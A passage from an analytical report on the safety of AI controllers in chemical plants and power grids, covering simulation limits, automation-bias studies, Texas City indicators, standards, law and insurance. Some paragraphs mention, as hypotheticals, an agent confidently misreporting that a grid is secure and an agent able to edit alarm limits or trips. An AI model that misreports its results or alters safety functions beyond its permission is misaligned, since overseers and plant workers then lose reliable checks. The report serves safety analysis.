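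The simulated plant is also easier to run than a real one. The simulation pauses while the agent chooses an action. The simulations used as a check start from a perfect copy of the plant, including things that no real operator could measure. The trips always read the true temperature and pressure, so a coated probe can't keep them from triggering. The reaction absorbs heat, so it can't overheat itself as the resin can. An agent that did well here might do much worse in a plant where it had two minutes to act on a false reading.

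### Direct control and power grids

Language models do worse when they replace the controller. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a test in which a language model controlled a process directly and failed to keep it steady. When the model only adjusted the settings of a conventional controller, it improved the response under normal conditions, but its adjustments became irregular when a sensor drifted. Sensor drift is a common fault and resembles the one that starts the accident in the resin plant.

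Published demonstrations for power grids are mostly about planning and repair. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes an agent that disconnects a line in a simulated grid and finds that the voltage is too high in two places. The agent lowers the settings of some generators, runs the simulation again and confirms that the problem is gone. This is a reasonable way to plan for a failure, but it would probably be too slow for an event as fast as the Iberian blackout.

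*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that tests its plans in an isolated simulation and automatically reverses those that fail. The paper concludes that these safeguards make the system suitable for critical infrastructure. This conclusion seems premature, since the evidence comes from standard test networks and a simulation can only catch problems it reproduces. If the simulated generators stay connected at a voltage that would disconnect real ones, a dangerous plan will pass.

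An agent can also be wrong about whether it has succeeded, and *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. In the pilot, an agent searches a model grid with 39 nodes for pairs of failures that would together overload other lines. A separate program, which the agent can't see, then checks the agent's report by recalculating the physics. A control room would need a similar check, because an operator who reads a confident report that the grid is secure has little reason to look further.

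### How well people catch the mistakes

The calculation for the resin plant used a one-in-ten chance that the operator would fail to respond to an alarm. Wen lists a one-in-a-hundred chance of error for a trained person who isn't under stress. Both are conventional values, and neither comes from observing people supervise a trained model.

Experiments on automation suggest that people can do much worse at catching problems when they rely on a computer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch the instruments in a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without a computer. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice in about 65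 percent of cases, even though other instruments, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

Automated warnings can mislead professionals too. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator experiment in which airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Other indicators showed that the engine was fine, but all the pilots who received the warning shut it down. Shutting down an engine that might be on fire is a cautious choice, so this is weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems. Stopping a reactor because of a false alarm is also the safer mistake, but shutting down equipment on a power grid for the same reason could cause a blackout.

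People seem to watch automation least carefully when it is consistent. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two other tasks while an automatic system managed simulated engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. When they had no other tasks, they caught nearly all the failures in both cases. A control room could therefore catch many more of an AI's failures by giving one person the sole job of watching it, but companies often buy automation to free operators for other work, which *Chemical Processing* mentions as a benefit of the Yokkaichi project.

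People can be slow to take over even when they know they have to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Plant operators usually have more time than drivers to respond to a runaway reaction, but they also have more to work out. A safety plan has to work for the slowest person on the shift, so the wide range matters more than the average.

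Training helps with some errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested 24 people on a simulated process control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the computer didn't report. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. If this also holds in control rooms, adding a colleague to the shift is a poor defence against problems that the automated system misses.

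The design of the display can help too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied people who used AI advice to make meals healthier. Some designs forced them to think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced blind agreement more than explanations of the advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

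Bach and colleagues found that research on AI in dangerous industries mostly measures people's own views, such as how much they trust a system. Those views can be a poor guide to how carefully people work. A company that chose the display its operators liked best could easily end up with the one that made them least careful.

None of these experiments gives a failure rate an engineer could use for the resin plant. The participants were often students, and nobody could get hurt. Trained operators with their own lives at stake would probably take more care. But the computers in these studies made several mistakes within hours, while the resin model might send one unsafe command in ten years, and rare mistakes are probably harder to notice. The resin company could get a better figure by occasionally inserting false advice into its simulator drills and counting how often the operators accept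 it. If Bahner, Hüper and Manzey are right, the drills would also make the operators more careful.

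## Rapid deployment and weak governance as warning signs

The cybersecurity adviser Bob Wilson relies on two leading indicators, rapid deployment and weak governance. They are useful for judging a company only if they are more common at companies that later have accidents than at companies that don't.

Suppose one company in a thousand has a serious accident each year. If 80 percent of the companies with accidents had deployed AI quickly, but so had 60 percent of the others, learning that a company deployed quickly raises its estimated risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. If 60 percent of the companies with accidents had overdue tests of their automatic trips, compared with 5 percent of the others, learning of an overdue test raises the estimate to about 12 in 1,000. These percentages are invented, but Wilson's signs probably resemble the first case, because so many companies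 are deploying AI quickly and so few have good rules for it. The signs might still warn of a growing risk across industry, but the evidence for that would be stronger if somebody had seen accidents follow them before.

### The refinery with the best injury rate

Process engineers learned from the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that the wrong indicator can be badly misleading. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that they had achieved a "best ever" injury rate. Eight months later, the explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that BP's executives had considered intervening beforehand but didn't because the refinery's injury rate had improved.

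An injury rate mostly counts slips, falls and other everyday accidents. Measurements more closely tied to the risk of an explosion were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and BP tracked the increase but didn't act on it. In more than three-quarters of the distillation tower's startups over five years, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge, and operators didn't report it. The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

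Other companies have made the same mistake. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, writes that Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries but managed its major hazards poorly. He adds that nobody in aviation would judge an airline's flight safety by how often its staff get hurt. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the CSB also found a preoccupation with injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor before the 2010 Macondo oil-well disaster.

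For an AI controller, the equivalent of the injury rate might be energy saved or hours without human intervention. The resin model could score well on both while silt filled the cooling jacket.

### Counting leaks and trips

After Texas City, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union to develop a standard for process-safety indicators. API's Recommended Practice 754 sorts events into four tiers. This is because, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016), minor events come before serious ones, so a rise in minor events may mean a serious one is near.

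| Tier | What it counts | Example in the resin plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major process-safety incidents | The reactor bursts |
| 2 | Less severe incidents | A small leak |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The automatic trip has to stop the reactor |
| 4 | Lapses in operating discipline | Somebody skips a test of the relief valve |

According to slides Keim prepared for API, the first two tiers have standard definitions and are meant for public reporting, while each company defines its own measures for tiers 3 and 4. A bad AI model would usually show up first in those last two tiers, where outsiders can't easily compare plants. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted the 2021 edition of the standard as an adequate response, although the committee behind it lacked the regulators, environmental groups and community leaders that CSB had wanted.

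Even without AI, there is little evidence that such indicators predict disasters. The Petroleum Safety Authority commissioned a literature review of 174 documents, *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, which found no proof or agreement about which indicators are valid. The Society of Petroleum Engineers summarises the review's main conclusion as a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of a major accident. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* also concludes that nobody has found the "silver bullet". It describes an ambiguous relationship between indicators of good management and the hidden faults that investigators keep finding after disasters.

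Major accidents are so rare that a company can hardly test an indicator against them. Investigators also look for warning signs at plants that have exploded, but seldom at similar plants that haven't, so nobody knows how many refineries had a 52 percent rise in leaks and no disaster. *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Kessler and Forest, 2012) proposed statistical tests of whether near misses, trips and relief device openings correlate with actual incidents. The same three measures would suit a plant with an AI controller.

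*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compared two indicators of AI governance with the number of incidents a month later, in what appear to be simulated healthcare organisations. One was the "orphan ratio", presumably the share of AI agents for which nobody is responsible. In a medium-sized organisation, its correlation with later incidents was 0.60, so it accounted for about 36 percent of the variation. In a large organisation, the correlation was about −0.5, so a higher ratio went with fewer incidents. The paper attributes this to incidents levelling off while the number of orphaned agents kept growing. If that also happens in real companies, the ratio could be a useful warning in one company and misleading in another.

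*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sensibly addresses this problem by recommending that companies compare what the leading indicators predicted with what later happened, adjusting the indicators accordingly. One such indicator is an unexpected activation of a fail-safe. The resin company could count how often the cooling loop falls back to its conventional controller, and check whether increases come before more trips.

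### How much AI is in industrial control

RCR Wireless (2026) reports that 61 percent of industrial organisations use AI in live operations, according to a survey of more than 1,000 operational technology decision-makers across 19 countries and 21 sectors. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) gives the breakdown, and Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) gives the same figures for utilities.

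| Stage of AI deployment | All industries | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mature and scaled | 20% | 17% |
| Broad, at several sites | 41% | 45% |
| Early, in selected areas | 25% | 23% |
| Exploring or piloting | 14% | 15% |

The 61 percent is the sum of the first two rows. Utilities are almost level with everyone else, at 62 percent. This can be consistent with the caution that American utility leaders expressed, because a utility that uses AI to forecast demand or inspect photographs of power lines could count as having broad deployment without letting AI control anything.

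The results were very different in another survey, HiveMQ's *Accelerating Industrial AI in 2026*. Only 7 percent of respondents said that AI was part of most of their core processes, while 36 percent were running pilots and 32 percent were doing research with no concrete plans. The difference could come from the wording of the questions or from who answered. Cisco sells industrial networks and HiveMQ sells software for industrial data, so each has a reason to ask about AI in a way that suits its products.

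Neither figure separates AI that advises from AI that controls. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, comes closer. It reports machine learning at 42 percent, generative and agentic AI at 40 percent, and "Physical AI / closed-loop systems" at 18 percent. These add up to 100, so they may be shares of all AI uses mentioned rather than shares of companies. The last category also seems to combine robots with process control, so 18 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the proportion of factories in which a trained model operates valves. Only about one in five AI uses had spread consistently across sites.

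Cisco's figures cover utilities, and Deloitte's cover manufacturers. The manufacturers use AI most in quality control (62 percent), followed by production (57 percent) and logistics (49 percent). A quality-control model that rejects scratched bottles carries far less risk of disaster than a model that could burst a reactor.

The best description of the roles AI plays in industry is still qualitative. CISA and its partner agencies place AI on the Purdue model, which numbers the layers of an industrial company from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Most of their examples above the local controllers are advisory. At level 2, a model alerts operators to abnormal equipment behavior, and at level 3 it predicts when machines will need maintenance. In their examples, agents appear only in the business layers. But 67 percent of HiveMQ's respondents named agentic AI and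 autonomous operations as a priority for 2026, so agents may spread to the lower layers.

Figures for business in general, or for other uses of AI in a plant, can easily be mistaken for figures on AI control. Cisco's report includes, beside its own chart, a finding about all kinds of companies that the share of leaders who say AI is transforming their company had more than doubled in a year, from 12 to 25 percent. That share could rise without any new AI controllers being installed. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7 percent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI, but only to protect industrial networks from attack.

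Deployment is almost certainly increasing, but these surveys don't show how fast, since that would require asking the same question in at least two different years. They also measure only exposure, and each installation could become more or less dangerous as exposure grows.

### Pressure to save money

Texas City is also the best-documented example of how commercial pressure weakens protection before an accident. BP's refining executives called for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again for 2005, although the refinery's manager got part of the second cut reversed. In 2002, staff completed 95 percent of the follow-up actions on process safety by the target date. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting these actions towards bonuses, and by 2004 the share completed on time had fallen to 79 percent. That year the refinery made over $1 billion in profit, more than any other BP refinery.

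In July 2004, the managers described a strategy of relying on staff and procedures wherever possible instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this would save capital but leave less margin for human error. AI creates a similar temptation. The resin company might decide that a model's temperature estimate is good enough and not buy a second probe.

Companies may be most tempted to use AI in the most hazardous parts of a plant. Among process manufacturers, Deloitte found the highest potential for improvement, 32 percent, in "Chemical / Physical Transformation", the stage that includes reactors. In the survey, 79 percent of respondents cited operational disruption as a risk of AI, but only 15 percent cited unreliable models, even though an unreliable model is an obvious cause of disruption. Fear of disruption might make owners test a model carefully, but it could also make them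 reluctant to shut a plant down when the model behaves strangely.

Better evidence of a race comes from the companies that develop AI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its models from months to days, though OpenAI said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Saeri and colleagues found that experts ranked competitive dynamics, a race to develop and deploy AI, level with dangerous capabilities as the most severe of the 24 risks, and put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent. These are reasons to worry about a language-model agent that a plant might buy, but not about a small controller that engineers trained for one column.

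There seems to be no public evidence that plant owners are cutting short their tests of trained controllers. In Yokkaichi, engineers tested the model in several stages before connecting it to the valves. But a company that skipped those stages would be unlikely to announce it. At Texas City, managers authorised the startup without the required safety review, when three important pieces of equipment were already known to be faulty. The public learned this only from the investigation.

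### The governments' advice

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is the most specific official advice on AI in operational technology. They advise owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that depends on them, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also advise owners to test a new system on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic non-production equipment, and only then in the plant.

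The agencies also want owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose which AI features a device contains and let the operator switch them off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These measures would help when the replacement for a worn-out part comes with AI built in.

All of the guidance is voluntary, and it lists gaps that the agencies can't fill on their own. International technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing, AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and it is unclear whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

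In a passage on emergency planning, the agencies write that "incidents are inevitable" to explain why owners need a plan for attacks on AI and for its failures. The phrase is not official support for the claim that a disaster is nearly inevitable, because most such incidents would not cause one.

The guidance shows that governments had noticed the problem by late 2025. Any improvement in plant governance depends on how many owners follow the advice, which nobody seems to have measured.

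### What the safety standards allow

Engineers already have detailed standards for equipment whose failure could kill people. The general one, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels for a safety function such as an automatic trip. At level 1, the function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter. The resin plant's trip, which fails 1 time in 100, is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

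The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions AI. One of its tables of software techniques marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4, though a designer can still use such a technique and justify it. A company that wanted a neural network to operate its safety trip would struggle to produce the evidence, because the standard calls for engineers to specify what the software should do and then verify that it does so.

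IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries and chemical plants. Two of its rules matter a great deal for AI, even when the AI is only in the ordinary control system. One forbids analysts to assume that this system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. That limit happens to be close to the resin model's rate of one unsafe command in ten years. The owner must therefore design the protection layers as though the AI might make a dangerous mistake about once a decade, however well it performs in trials.

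The other rule requires owners to compare how often the plant needs its trips with how often the designers assumed it would. If a new model caused twice as many trips as the old controller, an owner who followed the standard should notice.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that they can handle with extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. It also distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI that designers have separated well enough to have no effect. The resin model belongs in the indirect group as long as it can create conditions that require the trip. An agent that can edit alarm limits belongs there too, even if it looks like an office tool. If it can change the trip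 itself, it is arguably part of the safety function.

This is a useful way to classify AI, but a technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The standards are therefore quite strong on keeping AI out of safety functions, but offer only weak guidance on how to use it safely in them.

### Laws that apply to any software

Existing law still applies when an owner installs an AI controller. Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a process safety management standard for plants with large enough quantities of listed chemicals or flammable materials. These plants must analyse their hazards, maintain their safety equipment, and review any change to the technology before making it, unless they are replacing a part with an equivalent one. Replacing a conventional controller with a trained model almost certainly requires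 such a review. It is much less clear whether retraining the model every night does too, because the rule's drafters had no reason to consider it.

The EU's Seveso III directive requires operators of sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Britain has similar regulations and also requires employers to keep risks as low as is reasonably practicable. American grid operators have had to follow mandatory reliability standards since 2007. All of these duties still apply when a neural network makes the decision.

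The American standard depends largely on a list of chemicals, so it may not cover an unlisted mixture even if that mixture can react out of control and burst a vessel. This gap matters for the resin plant. In 2002, the CSB recommended closing it.

A law is also a poor indicator of safety if nobody enforces it. OSHA's standard already applied at Texas City, but EHS Today reported CSB's finding that OSHA had failed to enforce it there. OSHA carried out one planned process-safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA inspectors found 301 wilful violations.

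The EU's AI Act would add duties specific to AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI in products that already need outside safety approval. The duties were due to apply to these two groups from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

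The delay weakens governance of AI in European grids and waterworks, at least for a while. It matters less for chemical plants, which aren't in the first group, and it doesn't change the Seveso directive. Supporters could argue that duties are of little use until the technical standards explaining how to meet them are ready, and the gaps CISA describes make this argument reasonable.

### Accident reports and insurance

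American companies must tell the CSB within eight hours about an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. Under OSHA's standard, they must also start investigating within 48 hours any event that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. A covered plant may therefore already be legally required to investigate a near miss involving AI, but the results normally stay inside the company.

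These duties depend on the harm or danger, whatever the software, which helps safety because owners cannot escape them by arguing about what counts as AI. But AI accidents are harder to count, since a report can be complete without mentioning a model. As a simple remedy, CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then see whether the operator or the agent had raised the alarm limit.

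The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The deadline will be two days if the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This reporting requirement will probably have little effect until the Act's postponed duties apply. In California, developers of the largest AI models have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law doesn't cover small models, such as one that adjusts a cooling valve.

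Insurers might know something about AI risks that regulators don't, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to approve or reject such requests quickly. They argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains, and that insurers are among those who need a reliable way to check developers' claims.

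An insurer may exclude AI risks because it has too little data to set a price, even if it doesn't expect many accidents. It may also fear that one fault will produce thousands of claims at once, as the shared update did in the calculation for 10,000 plants. An executive at the broker Aon gave the Financial Times this second explanation. The exclusions reported so far also apply mainly to liability, such as claims over what a chatbot tells a customer, whereas an owner usually insures a reactor under a property policy.

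If exclusions did spread to industrial property, they could make plants safer, because an owner who has to pay for an explosion has more reason to prevent one. They could also leave victims without compensation if the owner goes bankrupt.

### Measurements that would tell more

Nobody appears to have shown that any of the usual warning signs predicts industrial accidents caused by AI, and nobody could have shown it directly because no such disaster has been recorded. Some measurements would still be better than others because they relate more closely to how protection fails.

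| Usual sign | Which way it points now | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in industry | Towards more exposure | Share of AI systems able to alter a trip, an alarm limit or another safety function |
| Commercial pressure | Towards haste among AI developers, unclear in plants | Safety tests that owners shortened or skipped before a startup |
| Official guidance | Towards better governance, but voluntary | Share of plants that have practised running without their AI |
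| Laws | Mixed: old duties remain, new EU duties are late | Process-safety inspections per hazardous plant each year |
| Incident reports | Upwards, mostly because of other uses of AI | Unsafe AI commands that operators or trips had to stop |
| Insurance exclusions | Towards more caution about liability | Price of property insurance for similar plants with and without AI control |

The first of these measurements is probably the most valuable, because a few poorly protected plants can account for most of the expected explosions. A survey could show that AI use had risen from 61 to 70 percent without showing whether the number of plants where an AI can disable both the alarm and the trip had halved or grown fivefold.

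Measuring it would take some work. An agent may have no official permission to change a trip but be able to do it through an engineer's account, so asking managers isn't enough. Someone has to check what each system can actually write to, which requires the inventory that CISA recommends.

A different problem with counting unsafe commands is that the events closest to a disaster are the rarest. Under API's guiding principles, reproduced by GlobalSpec, a statistically valid indicator needs a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, an adjustment for size and a fairly stable group of reporters. Suppose 100 resin plants pool their records, and each expects one unsafe command every ten years, or 10 a year in total. If an update doubled the rate, they would typically see 20, and a count that high would occur by chance in only about one year in 300. But operators stop nine out of ten unsafe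 commands, so the plants expect just one trip a year. Two or more trips would occur by chance in about one year in four, so nobody could tell whether the update was to blame.

Managers at a single plant would learn almost nothing from either count in the first few years. Companies therefore have to share their records before these indicators can work, without punishing the people who report. At Texas City, according to the refinery's own plan, staff weren't reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

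### The cost of waiting

Slower deployment and stricter rules have a downside, because AI can also prevent accidents. A model that monitors pumps for unusual vibrations may detect a failing bearing before it starts a fire. If a regulator delays that model by two years, some fires will happen that it would have prevented, and nobody will be able to identify which ones.

Suppose that 10,000 plants without AI each have an explosion once in 20,000 years, so there is one every two years on average. If AI would prevent a fifth of these, each year of delay allows an average of a tenth of an explosion that AI would have prevented. Now suppose that a year of delay is spent on testing, which removes a flaw that would have added 4 percent to the original explosion rate for five years. The testing then also prevents a tenth of an explosion, which offsets the harm from the delay. Nobody can measure a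 4 percent effect on events this rare, so people who favour speed and people who favour caution can both believe that their policy saves lives.

Texas City suggests that simpler technology could provide some of the benefit sooner. For over three hours, operators pumped liquid into the tower and took none out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. A trained model might well have detected the problem, but a screen comparing the flow in with the flow out would have shown it too, and the control room didn't have one. CISA advises owners to ask whether an established technology would meet their need before they choose AI, as it would have at Texas City.

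Where AI offers something new, the case for delaying it depends on what it can control. A model that only reads data and warns operators can do much less damage than one that controls a plant's cooling, though operators may come to rely on it too much. If a rule made both wait equally long, plants would go without the warning model's safety benefits because of the dangers of the controlling model.

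Regulation can also produce paperwork instead of safety. The CSB found a "check the box" habit at Texas City, where staff ticked off steps in the startup procedure that they hadn't completed. People could easily treat a long AI questionnaire the same way. But regulation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to manufacturers using AI. In Deloitte's survey, 34 percent cited regulatory and compliance concerns as an obstacle, slightly fewer than cited a lack of technical expertise and well below the 43 percent who cited cost.
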